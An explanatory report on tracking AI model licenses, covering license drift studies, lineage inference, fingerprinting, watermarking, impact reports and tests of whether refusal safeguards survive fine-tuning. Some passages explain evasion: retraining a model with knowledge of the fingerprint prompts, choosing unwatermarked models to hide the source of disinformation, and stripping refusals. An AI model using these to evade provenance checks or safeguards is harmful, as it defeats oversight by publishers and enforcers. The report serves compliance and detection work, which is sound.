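The paper reports that LicenseRec can solve 86.4% of license conflicts between models and applications. A conflict counted as solved if the engine could suggest at least one compatible kind of license for the application. Nobody changed an application's license, and the count didn't involve a lawyer's review of the suggestions.

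The figure therefore indicates how many conflicts might come from a poor choice of license rather than from components that can't be combined. It doesn't measure how the applications are used. A developer could accept LicenseRec's suggestion and still use a Llama model to give unlicensed medical advice.

For conflicts between datasets and models, the paper reports that the engine fixed 78.0% and that 14.2% were unresolvable. That leaves 7.8% unexplained.

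The number of conflicts a tool finds depends heavily on the matrix it uses. For the same links between models and applications, the LicenseRec matrix classified 35.5% as violations, compared with 3.2% for the matrix behind the European Union's Licensing Assistant and 1.1% for one from an earlier academic study. Jewitt and colleagues attribute the gap to model licenses that the other matrices don't cover. They read those licenses as requiring an application to include the original terms even if its own code has a different license.

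This reading is reasonable for an application that ships the weights. But a matrix compares two license names and doesn't record which actions trigger an obligation. The duty to supply a copy of the Llama agreement depends on distributing the model or a product that contains it, and many applications contain only a line of code that downloads the model when the program first runs. LicenseRec would flag these applications as well as those that ship the weights. The 35.5% is best read as the share of links that someone should review.

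### Languages that can express a purpose

The tools described so far track what a developer does to a model but not why anyone uses it. The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), can express both. An ODRL policy consists of permissions, prohibitions and duties, each of which can have constraints. According to W3C guidance, a permission is valid only if all its constraints are satisfied and its duties fulfilled. In the guidance's example, a bank's employee may use a dataset only in a display application, and the bank must report that access every quarter.

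Meta's infrastructure ban could look like this in ODRL:

```json
{ "prohibition": [ {
    "target": "urn:example:llama-4",
    "action": "use",
    "constraint": [ {
      "leftOperand": "purpose",
      "operator": "eq",
      "rightOperand": "urn:example:operating-critical-infrastructure"
    } ]
} ] }
```

A program can read this and compare the purpose with the one on a product's record. ODRL defines "purpose" as something a policy can restrict, but leaves the list of possible purposes to its users. If Meta named a purpose "operating-critical-infrastructure" and the camera maker recorded "traffic-control", a program would find no match. Emde and Jaeger suggested ODRL as a possible format for OSADL's checklists in 2017, though OSADL now publishes them in its own JSON format.

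Genomics researchers do have a shared list of purposes. People who donate DNA often consent only to certain kinds of research, and the Data Use Ontology, a standard from the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, provides codes for those limits. A dataset can be open to general research, to health and medical research, or only to research on a named disease. Other codes add conditions, such as nonprofit use only or approval by an ethics board.

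A researcher who wants a dataset applies for it and declares the planned study. Software can compare the declaration with the dataset's codes and, for example, flag a heart disease study that requests data limited to diabetes research. A data access committee then decides whether to release the data.

This works because the committee holds the data and can refuse access. Applicants are also usually identifiable researchers whose institutions are accountable for them. But once a publisher has released a model's weights, a person who doesn't want to declare a purpose can often get a copy from somebody else. The codes would also help more with some bans than with others. A company might honestly declare that it plans to use a model for medical advice or immigration work, but someone planning fraud won't declare it.

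Neither SPDX nor CycloneDX includes ODRL or the Data Use Ontology, so a supplier would have to put an ODRL policy or a purpose code in an extension field. The W3C's Data Catalog Vocabulary, a standard for describing datasets, has let publishers attach an ODRL policy since its second version in 2020, but it doesn't supply a list of purposes.

### Worked example: Llama 4 in a customer-support product

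Suppose a software company in Chicago fine-tunes a Llama 4 model on support tickets. It sells the result as an assistant that retailers install on their own servers, so the weights ship with the product. The company's obligations come from the license agreement and the acceptable use policy, which ScanCode LicenseDB stores in full.

The list below counts each lettered item in the policy, and each of the two numbered items without letters, as one obligation, for a total of 29. It leaves out the agreement's clauses on trademarks, warranties, liability and lawsuits, which lawyers would handle separately. The obligations fall into three groups, based on what would show that the company complies.

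**Shipped files: 5.** Someone can check these by looking at the product and its documentation.

| Obligation | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Include a copy of the agreement | the package |
| Keep Meta's attribution line in a "Notice" file | the package |
| Display "Built with Llama" | the interface, website or documentation |
| Start the fine-tuned model's name with "Llama" | the model's name |
| Tell end users about known dangers of the system | the documentation |

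**Facts about the company: 2.** These don't depend on the product's files or on how anyone uses it.

| Obligation | Fact needed |
|---|---|
| Get a separate license if the company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users | the user count for the month before Llama 4's release |
| Don't rely on the license for multimodal models if based in the European Union | the principal place of business |

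**Conduct after release: 22.** Compliance depends on what the company and its customers do with the model.

| Subject | Obligations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Law and other people's rights | no crime; no harassment; no discrimination in jobs, credit, housing or essential services; no unlicensed professional practice; no handling of private information without a legal right; no infringement; no malware; no removal of safety measures | 8 |
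| Death or injury | no military, nuclear or espionage uses; no illegal weapons; no illegal drugs; no operation of critical infrastructure, transport or heavy machinery; no promotion of self-harm or harm to others; no content meant to incite violence | 6 |
| Deception | no fraud or disinformation; no defamation; no spam; no impersonation without consent; no passing off output as human; no fake reviews or engagement | 6 |
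| Outside tools | no use with tools designed for unlawful content, and no linking of their output to Meta | 1 |
| Termination | delete the model if Meta ends the agreement after a breach | 1 |

About three quarters of the obligations are in the conduct group, though the exact number depends on how one counts. Counting the six examples under the policy's ban on illegal activity separately would bring the group to 27 obligations.

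The company can partly check three of the 22 before release. It can check that the assistant's greeting doesn't present it as a person, though the model might still generate that claim when a shopper asks. It can confirm that its contracts give it the right to process the names and addresses in support tickets. And it can test whether fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals, although the policy forbids only intentional removal. Moving all three out of the conduct group would leave 19.

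Sorting obligations into the shipped files group also hides some need for judgment. A script can find a page of warnings in the documentation, but it can't tell whether the page covers every danger the company knows about.

The bans also cover customers' use of the model, because the company promises not to "allow others to use" it for the listed purposes. If a retailer had the assistant write fake reviews, Meta could ask whether the company had allowed it. The sensible precaution is to copy the bans into each retailer's contract. A compliance tool can check that every contract has the clause, but not whether the retailers obey it. McDuff and colleagues describe tools for tracking whether people follow a license as "severely lacking".

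For a release with all its paperwork in order, including a reviewed warnings page, the policy engine outlined earlier would return seven PASS results and mark the 21 bans UNKNOWN. It would skip the duty to delete the model, since Meta hasn't ended the agreement. The company could change some of the UNKNOWN results to PASS by declaring that the product is for customer support, which has nothing to do with weapons or power stations. A declared purpose doesn't help with the bans on harassment, spam and misuse of private information, because a support assistant can do all of these while answering customers.

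## How license terms get lost between dataset, model and application

The Chicago company knew which license to check because it was working directly from Llama 4. Someone who downloads a model that several strangers have modified often knows only what the last of them wrote on the model card. License drift, which some studies call license laundering, is the loss or replacement of license terms as a work passes from dataset to model to application. Researchers have measured it several times and found that use restrictions mostly disappear by the end of the chain, while permissive labels mostly remain.

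### Why each person has to pass the terms on

A license can bind a later user as a contract or as a limit on a copyright permission. A contract doesn't bind someone who has never seen its terms, because they haven't agreed to them. With a copyright permission, someone who redistributes the work can't pass on more permission than they received. A wrong license label therefore doesn't cancel the owner's rights, even if later users don't know about them. How far copyright protects trained weights is unsettled, so use restrictions depend heavily on each person passing the terms on to the next.

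Suppose a lab releases a model under OpenRAIL-M, which bans medical advice. A developer fine-tunes the model and uploads the result with an MIT label, and a startup builds a symptom checker on it. The developer has broken OpenRAIL-M, which requires derivatives to carry the same use restrictions. The startup has accepted only the MIT license, which allows any use. Its scanner, bill of materials and policy engine will show no violation, because all three rely on the developer's label. The lab can still pursue the developer, but its claim against the startup is much less certain.

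Chains among models alone can be long. *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* (Stalnaker, 2025) traced 53,151 lines of descent as of July 2024. The average line had 6.2 models and the longest had 40. In 82.9% of the lines, the owner of the last model owned none of the others, so the license terms had to pass from one owner to another. If five people in a row each passed the terms on 90% of the time, the terms would reach the end 59% of the time.

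Tracing a model back to its parent is also error-prone. Stalnaker found 16,477 cases where an uploader named a parent model without its owner, which is ambiguous when models share a name. For example, 39 other models had the same name as the well-known "roberta-base". In 675 cases, a model's metadata listed the model as its own parent.

### The July 2026 chain study

*Don't Trust the Label* traces licenses along 232,270 chains, each made up of one dataset, one model trained on it, and one GitHub application that uses the model. Jewitt and colleagues built the chains much as they had for their permissive-washing audit, taking dataset and model licenses from Hugging Face metadata and application licenses from ScanCode.

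The chains from dataset to model to application cover 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications, and a popular model appears in many chains. The text-embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 lists 21 training datasets, and 1,656 applications use it, so it could account for up to 34,776 chains, or 15% of the total. The results therefore describe widely used models better than typical ones.

Jewitt and colleagues sorted the licenses into seven categories:

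| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache-2.0, BSD-3-Clause |
| Copyleft | GPL, AGPL |
| Sharealike | CC BY-SA, LGPL, MPL |
| ML License | OpenRAIL, Llama license |
| CC-Restrictive | Creative Commons licenses that ban commercial use or modified versions |
| Public Domain | CC0, Unlicense |
| Unknown | an empty field, "unknown", "other" |

A category survives a step if the next item's license belongs to the same category. Going from MIT to Apache-2.0 counts as survival, and so does going from the Llama license to OpenRAIL-M. The Llama license and OpenRAIL-M have different bans, so the rates for model licenses probably overstate how often particular terms were kept. The end-to-end rate compares the dataset's category directly with the application's, ignoring the model in between. The team calculated all these rates on the 87,639 chains in which the dataset, model and application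 each had a known license.

Licenses written for models carried over in 55.8% of dataset-to-model steps but only 4.2% of model-to-application steps. The code model StarCoder has a responsible-AI license, and 314 of the 321 applications that use it and have a known license dropped its license category. Permissive licenses carried over from dataset to application in 95.1% of chains, but every category with stronger obligations did so in less than 7%. Sharealike terms, for example, carried over in 739 of 15,678 chains.

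For model licenses, multiplying the dataset-to-model rate (55.8%) by the model-to-application rate (4.2%) gives about 2.3%, but the measured end-to-end rate may differ. Of 1,000 chains that start with a use-restricted dataset, about 558 would reach a model in the same category, and about 23 of those would reach an application in it. The other 442 would lose the category at the model, but some of their applications may have a model license for unrelated reasons. If 2% do, that adds nine chains and raises the end-to-end rate to 3.2%.

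Multiplying the rates also assumes that the second step doesn't depend on the first. The 4.2% covers every application built on a model with such a license, including models trained on MIT-licensed data. Models trained on use-restricted data may attract developers who behave differently.

Most GitHub applications have a permissive license whatever they contain, so a permissive dataset will usually end up in a permissive application even if nobody looked at its license. This explains the 95.1% without assuming that developers were careful. In their February 2026 audit of permissive licenses, Jewitt and colleagues also checked whether the copyright notices these licenses require had been passed on, looking only at datasets and models whose own paperwork was complete. Only 27.59% of models kept the dataset's notice, and 5.75% of applications kept the model's.

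#### Chains with a missing license

In 62.3% of the 232,270 chains, at least one item had no known license. Among chains whose dataset had an unknown license, 88.8% had a model with a known one. For example, the image collection ImageNet-1K has no license listed on Hugging Face, yet 208 of the 243 models trained on it have a known license.

Among datasets with unknown licenses, the top 10% account for 89.5% of the dataset-to-model steps in which the model declares a license that the dataset didn't. Settling the license status of a few datasets would therefore clarify the terms in many chains, though this could be hard where the publisher doesn't own the material.

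Terms also disappear altogether. About a quarter of the chains with a known model license end in an application with no license.

#### Limits of the study

The study tracks license labels, so a changed label does not prove a breach. An application's license may cover only its own code. Developers also often rely on fair use when they train on a dataset, and may then not need its license. US courts decide fair use case by case.

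The "Unknown" category includes "other", so a model with a custom license could count as having none. The study also excluded 12.2% of the candidate chains because they contained license names that didn't fit any category.

Like the permissive-washing audit, the study could follow only the 7.1% of Hugging Face models that declare their training data, and the publishers of those models may be either more or less careful than others. The study also leaves out closed commercial products, because all the applications come from public code on GitHub.

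### Why other studies report different numbers

Jewitt and colleagues' September 2025 audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, classified 128,568 of 362,424 model-to-application links (35.5%) as violations. They describe these as cases where permissive terms replaced restrictive ones, which is true of at least 124,825 of them (34.4% of all links). In by far the most common pattern, with 109,214 cases, a permissive license replaced a model license.

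Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain*, compared models with their parent models instead. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, looked at applications, models and datasets together. The four headline figures measure different things:

| Study | What it counted | What counts as a problem | Result |
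|---|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker and colleagues | 274,104 parent-child pairs of models | any difference in license | 24% |
| Jewitt and colleagues, September 2025 | 362,424 model-to-application links | licenses that conflict under the team's rules | 35.5% |
| Jewitt and colleagues, July 2026 | 87,639 chains with three known licenses | a license category missing at the next step | 37.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | chains from 12,180 code repositories | a later license that allows more than the earlier one | 52% |

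The 24% isn't a violation rate. Stalnaker and colleagues found 11,001 cases where a noncommercial Creative Commons license became Apache-2.0, which removes a restriction. They also found 7,427 changes in the opposite direction, and developers are usually allowed to add restrictions to an Apache-2.0 model. In 19,435 pairs, the parent had a license and the child had none.

Wang and colleagues define conflicts most broadly. They count missing licenses, and also combinations of MIT and Apache-2.0, which most companies use together without concern. They reported 60 conflicts to developers, who had confirmed 11 and fixed eight by the time of writing. The unanswered reports may still be correct, but 52% is best read as an upper estimate.

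The two audits by Jewitt and colleagues also report different rates at which applications keep model licenses, 0.4% in 2025 and 4.2% in 2026. Their samples differ, since the 2025 audit included popular models that don't declare their training data. The 2025 audit also recorded 513,561 licenses in 136,375 repositories, nearly four each, and about 90% of these licenses were permissive, which may have lowered its rate.

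The count depends partly on how an audit decides that an application uses a model. In June, SAILResearch (2026), the group's code account, released a rebuilt version of the data for the permissive-license audit that excludes links supported only by comments or other text that never runs. Whichever figure is closer to the truth, more than 95% of the model licenses in both samples were missing from the application's label.

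### Books3

Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from the pirate library Bibliotik, circulated under an MIT license label although the rights holders had given no permission. According to Jewitt and colleagues, developers trained models including Anthropic's Claude, Meta's LLaMA and BloombergGPT on it and released them under their own terms. Downstream users of those models had no sign of the problem. In 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents copyright owners, forced the dataset to be withdrawn.

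In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a wider dispute over pirated books, a US federal court accepted fair use as a defense for training on the books, but not for obtaining and keeping pirated copies. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. Jewitt and colleagues present this as the cost of the Books3 problem, though they don't show that the settlement paid for copies from that dataset. The ruling does establish that liability depended on where the copies came from, and a label added later could not change that.

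Books3 also shows that comparing license labels can miss a problem with the original label. If a dataset, model and application were all labeled MIT, as in a chain that began with Books3, the license would appear to have been preserved throughout. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have had to ask whether the person who chose the MIT label for Books3 had any right to license the books.

### Why developers drop the terms

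Jewitt and colleagues suggest several reasons why license terms get lost. Developers may not know that a model's terms affect them, or may pick a permissive license because it is familiar and easy. They may also believe that an application's own license overrides the model's. None of these studies interviewed developers, so the evidence for these reasons is indirect.

Confusion about model licenses is common. Wang and colleagues read 592 license discussions on GitHub and Hugging Face. Questions about what a license means or allows made up 21.1% of the discussions about models, compared with 3.6% of those about code. Half of the model discussions were still unresolved after two years, while 61% of the GitHub discussions closed within a day. Many other people presumably have questions about a model's license but never ask.

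Convenience may explain why uploaders relabel models, since `apache-2.0` is a familiar option in the license field. Some uploaders also don't comply with terms that are easy to follow. The Llama 3 license requires the names of derivative models to start with "Llama", but 914 of the 3,335 models labeled with that license didn't have "llama" anywhere in their names.

Copyleft licenses carried over in 39.0% of model-to-application steps, about nine times the rate for model licenses. GitHub developers know the GPL and their tools flag it, which suggests that familiarity and tool support matter, though people who choose a GPL model may already be working on GPL projects. Copyleft licenses carried over in only 0.9% of dataset-to-model steps, where developers lack that familiarity and tool support.

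The belief that an application's license overrides the model's is legally wrong but partly right in practice. An MIT label on an application can't release StarCoder's weights from their license. But if the repository contains only code that downloads StarCoder, its author can license that code under MIT. The September 2025 audit found that 81.5% of repositories that call proprietary AI services also have permissive licenses. Few people would call that drift, because the service's terms bind whoever holds the account. Much of the loss between model and application may likewise come from repositories that label their code correctly but don't mention the model's terms.

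The application's author could fix this by naming the model and its license in the README and the bill of materials, without changing the application's own license. The model's publisher can also require people to accept the terms on Hugging Face before downloading. Whoever runs the application then sees the terms, even if its author never mentions them. Stalnaker found such gates on about 7,200 of 760,460 models in 2024. A gate covers only the publisher's copy, so anyone who uploads a modified copy elsewhere on the platform can omit it.

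The excuse is much weaker for someone who uploads a fine-tuned or quantized model, because they are distributing a version of the weights, and pass-on clauses apply to distribution.

### Inferring a model's parent without the label

If a model card omits the parent model, it may still be possible to identify the parent from the weights. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only a little, so they stay closer to the parent's than to those of unrelated models. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) uses this to rebuild family trees by linking the models whose weights are closest, then using the shape of each model's weight distribution to work out which came first.

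License terms pass from parent model to child, so it matters which model came first. If a Llama model and an unlabeled model have similar weights, somebody still has to show that the unlabeled one came second.

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, tested the distance between models' weights as a sign of lineage on 25 small family trees of models they had built. This measure identified every parent-child link but not which model was the parent. Their own method, TRACE-Edge, uses only the probability that a model assigns to a given text, which some online services report, so it doesn't need the weights.

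The method relies on the fact that fine-tuning makes a model better at predicting its training examples, and that its descendants inherit the improvement. For each candidate parent, it measures how much better or worse the child predicts examples from each training task. The score is the largest gain minus either the second-largest gain or the largest loss, whichever is bigger. Suppose a model was trained on math and then on translation. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

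| Candidate parent | Math | Translation | Summaries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on math (the true parent) | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Original base model | +0.6 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Sibling trained on math, then summaries | 0 | +0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| The model's own child, trained further on summaries | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Only the true parent shows a large gain on one task and almost no change on the others. TRACE-Edge then picks the family tree with the highest total score.

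It identified the right parent 74% of the time when the testers had the actual training examples, and 56% when they had similar examples the models had not seen. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time in most of these trees. The testers also assumed that the verifier knew the original base model and every fine-tuning task, and that no model was missing from the tree. An outsider rarely knows all that. A reviewer can use a method with 56% accuracy to decide where to look, but it would be a poor basis for accusing anyone of a violation.

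Other methods suit a publisher who suspects a particular model. *Stemma* (2026) compares the publisher's model with the text that a suspect service returns, but it assumes that nobody has altered the service to evade the test. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact statistical tests that rely on the original developer's training data, so Meta could run them internally but a customer doing due diligence could not.

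Merged models have several parents, so methods that look for a single parent don't work on them. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that returns a set of likely ancestors, including all the true ones at a chosen confidence level, and tests it on 455 Hugging Face models. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) sorts 58 models into five families with 94% accuracy. A family name may not be enough for a license review, since Llama 2 and Llama 4 have different terms.

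Hugging Face is in the best position to use these methods because it already holds the weights. It could compare each new upload with the best-known restricted models and ask the uploader to explain a close match. That would catch many fine-tuned models whose parent is unlisted or listed wrongly. The comparison wouldn't recover the licenses of the parent's training data, because it identifies only related models.

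## Detecting a prohibited use

If Hugging Face compared every upload with the best-known models and found that an unlabeled one came from Llama 4, a reviewer would know which license applies but not whether anyone was breaking its use restrictions. License scanners check whether a product contains a model, not what people do with the product.

Two hypothetical cases show what other evidence can add. In one, a group downloads a Llama 4 model, runs it on its own server and posts thousands of fake eyewitness comments before an election. In the other, a company builds a health chatbot on the same model and puts it on a public website, where it diagnoses visitors without a licensed professional involved. Meta's policy forbids the comments as disinformation and the diagnoses as unlicensed practice of a profession.

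### Code scanning, manual review and community reports

McDuff and colleagues describe three existing ways to monitor open source code: automated scanning, manual code review, and community reports. They call the tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking".

They write that scanning can find code under a responsible-AI license but may be less effective at detecting how someone uses it. In both cases the software stays on a private server, so an outsider can't scan it. The chatbot company could scan its own code and find the Llama license, but it would get the same result if the chatbot recommended films, so the scan can't show whether the use is prohibited.

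Manual review can establish what a model is used for. A reviewer who reads "You are an experienced physician" in the chatbot's configuration can spot the problem within a minute. But the company has to give the reviewer access, and the election group would never agree to that.

Community reports depend on people noticing misuse and knowing whom to tell. Meta lists four channels at the end of its Llama 4 policy: a public issue tracker for problems with the model, a form for risky outputs, a page for security bugs, and an email address for policy violations and unlicensed uses. Meta doesn't promise in the policy to reply or investigate.

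This could work for the health chatbot. A visitor who receives a dangerous diagnosis can save the conversation and send it in, and the "Built with Llama" notice that the license requires would point them to Meta. If the company left out the notice, the visitor would probably complain to the company or a health regulator instead. Readers of the election comments might suspect that the comments are fake, but would have no reason to connect them with Llama.

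McDuff and colleagues want better tools partly because small publishers can't do this work by hand. They suggest public complaint sites, like the question-and-answer site Open Source Stack Exchange, where people could report suspected violations. They warn that without better tools, people may grow cynical about the licenses and break them more often. They also expect some developers would instead make their models perform badly in certain domains.

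The paper's evidence consists of license counts, which show that many publishers want use restrictions. It doesn't measure how often people break those restrictions, so it doesn't show how many violations a better tool would find.

### Gated downloads and hosting logs

Publishers that make people accept the terms before downloading a model can also collect their contact details, ask how they plan to use it and approve each request by hand. This gives the publisher a dated record of who agreed to which terms.

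That record would help Meta show that the company behind the health chatbot had accepted the policy. If the company had honestly written "medical assistant" on the form, Meta could have asked questions before the download. The election group could register with a throwaway email address or use an ungated copy. A gate also collects no information after the download, so it would not detect a company that later changes its plans.

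A company that hosts a model for others can log and review how they actually use it, because their prompts and the model's answers pass through its computers. A company that only rents out servers normally knows the customer's name, payments and computing use, but not the prompts. If the election group owns its server, no outside company has even those records. Techdirt's *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder* (2026) quotes the legal blog IPKat, which makes the same point about copyright, that people who run models locally don't share their data with AI companies.

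The most direct evidence would be the chatbot company's logs, which would contain every diagnosis. But the company has no reason to give them to Meta, which would probably need a court order to see them. If the company rents access to Llama from a hosting service, that service may have its own logs and could suspend the account under its own terms.

Even complete logs need interpretation, because a request for "200 comments from worried residents" could come from the election group, a novelist, or a researcher testing a spam filter.

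### Model fingerprints

A fingerprint is a feature that lets a tester recognize a model and its descendants. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that fingerprints can come from a model's weights, its internal activity as it runs, or its answers to chosen prompts. An outsider can only send prompts to the health chatbot, and can't send any to the election group's server.

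Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, present a method called LLMPrint that needs only answers:

1. The publisher picks about 300 pairs of words. For each pair, it searches for a prompt that makes its model slightly more likely to begin the answer with one word than with the other.
2. It sends each prompt to the suspect model 100 times and notes which word of the pair appears more often.
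3. It calculates the share of pairs on which the suspect has the same preference as the original.
4. It compares that share with the results for models known to be unrelated.

The preference has to be slight because a strong one, such as "the" over "zebra", would be common to many models. The threshold in the last step is the unrelated models' average plus a chosen number of standard deviations. If they agreed with the original on 55% of pairs on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points, a threshold three standard deviations higher would be 67%. A suspect that agreed on 80% would count as a descendant. (These numbers are invented.)

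Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on five original models and about 700 modified versions, which they chose largely by popularity on Hugging Face. It recognized 87% to 96% of the versions with further training and 81% to 98% of the quantized ones from their answers alone. It wrongly matched at most 1.5% of unrelated models. Most of the modified versions it missed had lost much of their general ability, so a company would have little reason to use them.

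Those error rates still matter in a large search. Suppose Alibaba tested 1,000 chatbots, 100 of which used its Qwen3-8B model. At the rates measured for that model, LLMPrint would correctly flag about 94 and wrongly flag about 14, so about one in eight matches would be false.

Commercial chatbots are also harder to test than bare models. They add hidden instructions, retrieve documents and vary how they choose words. *SoK* (2025), a review of fingerprinting methods, lists all three as things that may affect a fingerprint. LLMPrint's 30,000 queries took about 28 minutes on the team's own hardware, but a public website might block that many.

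The publisher must also keep its prompts secret. Hu and colleagues found that someone who has the prompts and word pairs can retrain a model to evade detection completely, while someone who knows only the general method almost always fails. A publisher that revealed its prompts in a dispute might not be able to use them again.

Some publishers fingerprint a model before release by teaching it a secret question and answer. The evidence on whether these fingerprints survive fine-tuning is mixed. According to *FPEdit* (2025), models retain such pairs poorly when the publisher inserts them by ordinary fine-tuning, because later training overwrites them. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) generates the fingerprint's weights directly and reports that most of its models kept the fingerprint almost perfectly after further training on general instructions or medical conversations. The developer of a health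 chatbot might well train on medical conversations, but two datasets are a narrow test.

Researchers mostly propose using fingerprints to settle who owns a model. For example, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) uses patterns in the weights to suggest that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE model may derive from Qwen-2.5 14B, but it doesn't prove this. A fingerprint can't distinguish a lawful Llama chatbot from an unlawful one. But any visitor can see that the health chatbot gives diagnoses, so a fingerprint showing that it runs on Llama would supply the remaining evidence.

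### Watermarks in the output

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text a model writes. A tester needs only the text to detect it, so watermarking is the only method that could link the election comments to a model.

In a common watermark design, a secret key is used to mark part of the vocabulary as "green" before the model generates each token (a word or piece of a word), and the model slightly favors green tokens. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 6. A text with 90 green tokens would be 6.5 standard deviations above the average, which almost never happens by chance.

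A company that hosts its model can add this preference as the model writes. People who download the weights can skip that step, as Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*. The publisher therefore has to build the preference into the weights, where later modifications can damage it. In their tests on Llama-2-7B, five such watermarks mostly survived quantization and pruning (deleting some of the weights), but not fine-tuning on general web text.

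Later designs improve on this. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) alters only the model's final layer. To test a text, the publisher calculates how much more likely it is under the marked model than under a private, unmarked copy. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) trains a watermark while repeatedly simulating a merge with an unmarked model. The watermark survives merging much better than earlier ones, but ordinary fine-tuning still weakens it. *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026) retested OpenStamp in November. OpenStamp still detected 86% to 95% of texts after quantization or pruning, but far fewer after fine-tuning.

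| Study | Fine-tuning | False positives | Watermarked text detected afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, five watermarks | 500 steps on web text, all weights | 5% | 9–48% |
| Bakshi and colleagues, OpenStamp on Llama-2-7B | instruction data | 1% | 100% of news-style text, 70% of answers to instructions |
| Scharff and colleagues, watermarks trained into the weights | specialist data, such as math | 1% | about 15–40% |
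| Shekhar and colleagues, OpenStamp | 500 steps on web text, with an adapter | none in 500 texts | 29% on Llama-2-7B, 12% on Mistral-7B |

Text length probably explains part of the difference between the two OpenStamp results. Bakshi and colleagues used 200-token passages in their main experiments, while Shekhar and colleagues used 64-token passages, which contain less evidence for a detector to use. Social media comments are often even shorter. The election group would also generate its comments by giving the model instructions, and instruction tuning weakened detection most for text produced that way.

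The group could also have another model reword the comments. OpenStamp still detected 91% of paraphrased text from Llama-2-7B and 79% from Mistral-7B, so rewording wouldn't reliably hide the source. The group could hide it by choosing a model with no watermark instead. OpenStamp requires that the original weights have never been public, so Meta can't add it to Llama 4, whose weights are already public.

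Everyone who downloads a model gets the same weights and therefore the same watermark. A match could suggest that a particular model wrote the election comments, but not who ran it, and a harmless poem from that model would have the same watermark. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that their score isn't a formal statistical test, because unmarked texts from different sources score differently. An expert witness therefore could not give a court one error rate for all texts.

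A watermark would add little in the health chatbot case. An investigator could collect enough text for a reliable test, but would learn only which model the chatbot uses.

### Impact reports and the ImpACT licenses

A license can instead require people to declare what they intend to do. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research organization, tried this with its ImpACT licenses in 2023. Ai2 initially designed them for OLMo, its planned open language model, according to GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI takes new approach to managing AI risks*. The terms depended on whether Ai2 rated a model or dataset as low, medium or high risk. Users could share low-risk material with or without changes, medium-risk material only in modified form, and high-risk material not at all.

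Under Ai2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024), anyone who releases a modified model or dataset must first tell Ai2 what it is for, usually in a "Derivative Impact Report". The form took a few minutes and asked for details such as a name, an email address and the intended use. Ai2 called it a "good-faith self-reporting tool" and could publish the answers. To encourage honest reports, the license ends for anyone who sues another person over what that person reported. People who break the use restrictions have 30 days to fix the problem, after which Ai2 may end their license and publicly name them.

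Ai2 applied the ImpACT license to Dolma, a text dataset for training language models, in August 2023. In April 2024 it moved Dolma to ODC-BY, which requires attribution and has no use restrictions. Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) explains that researchers had used Dolma in unexpected ways, such as predicting what data closed models had trained on, and needed a more flexible license. The announcement doesn't mention the impact reports, so it doesn't show how well they worked.

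Ai2 released the first OLMo models under Apache-2.0 in February 2024, before this switch, although McDuff and colleagues credit the switch with allowing Ai2 to release the models under that license.

If Llama had similar terms, an honest chatbot company would write "health advice" on the form, and a reviewer could object before the launch. But the company might not have to file a report if its chatbot runs an unmodified model. Under Ai2's summary, an application that uses the weights is a derivative, but the license's definition of a model derivative covers only modified models and models trained to imitate the original. The election group releases comments and no model, so it would have nothing to report even if it were honest.

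### Testing whether safeguards remain

A safety condition is easier to check because it concerns the model itself. Modified versions without the original safeguards circulate openly. Anyone with suitable hardware can download a published model, give it a fixed set of requests that the original model refuses, and count the refusals.

Suppose the parent model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests. If a fine-tuned version refuses 10, its safeguards are clearly gone. If it refuses 88, the difference could be due to chance, and the tester should use more requests. With 1,000 requests, a fall from 950 refusals to 880 is very unlikely to happen by chance. A platform could run this test on each new upload and show the result beside the license, without learning anything about the people who download the model.

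The test measures how the model behaves, so a lawyer still has to compare the result with the license. The test can't show whether someone weakened the refusals on purpose, which matters under Meta's policy. Testing the weights alone would also miss a replacement guardrail in a separate filter, which might satisfy NVIDIA's clause.

A tester could use the health chatbot's website to check whether the whole product refuses harmful requests, but couldn't tell whether the refusals come from the model or from a filter. That may be enough to check compliance with NVIDIA's clause. The tester couldn't test the election group's model unless the group published it. Passing the test wouldn't make either use lawful, since a model with all its safeguards can still write a plausible comment or a wrong diagnosis.

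### The privacy cost of monitoring users

A publisher could see what the election group is doing only if every copy of the model ran with software that sends the prompts back. Many people run models locally to avoid that. A hospital may do so to keep patient records in the building, and a law firm may do so to protect its clients' secrets. Both would lose that protection, but the election group could remove the reporting software because it controls the machine. Monitoring local users would therefore mostly expose people who obey the license.

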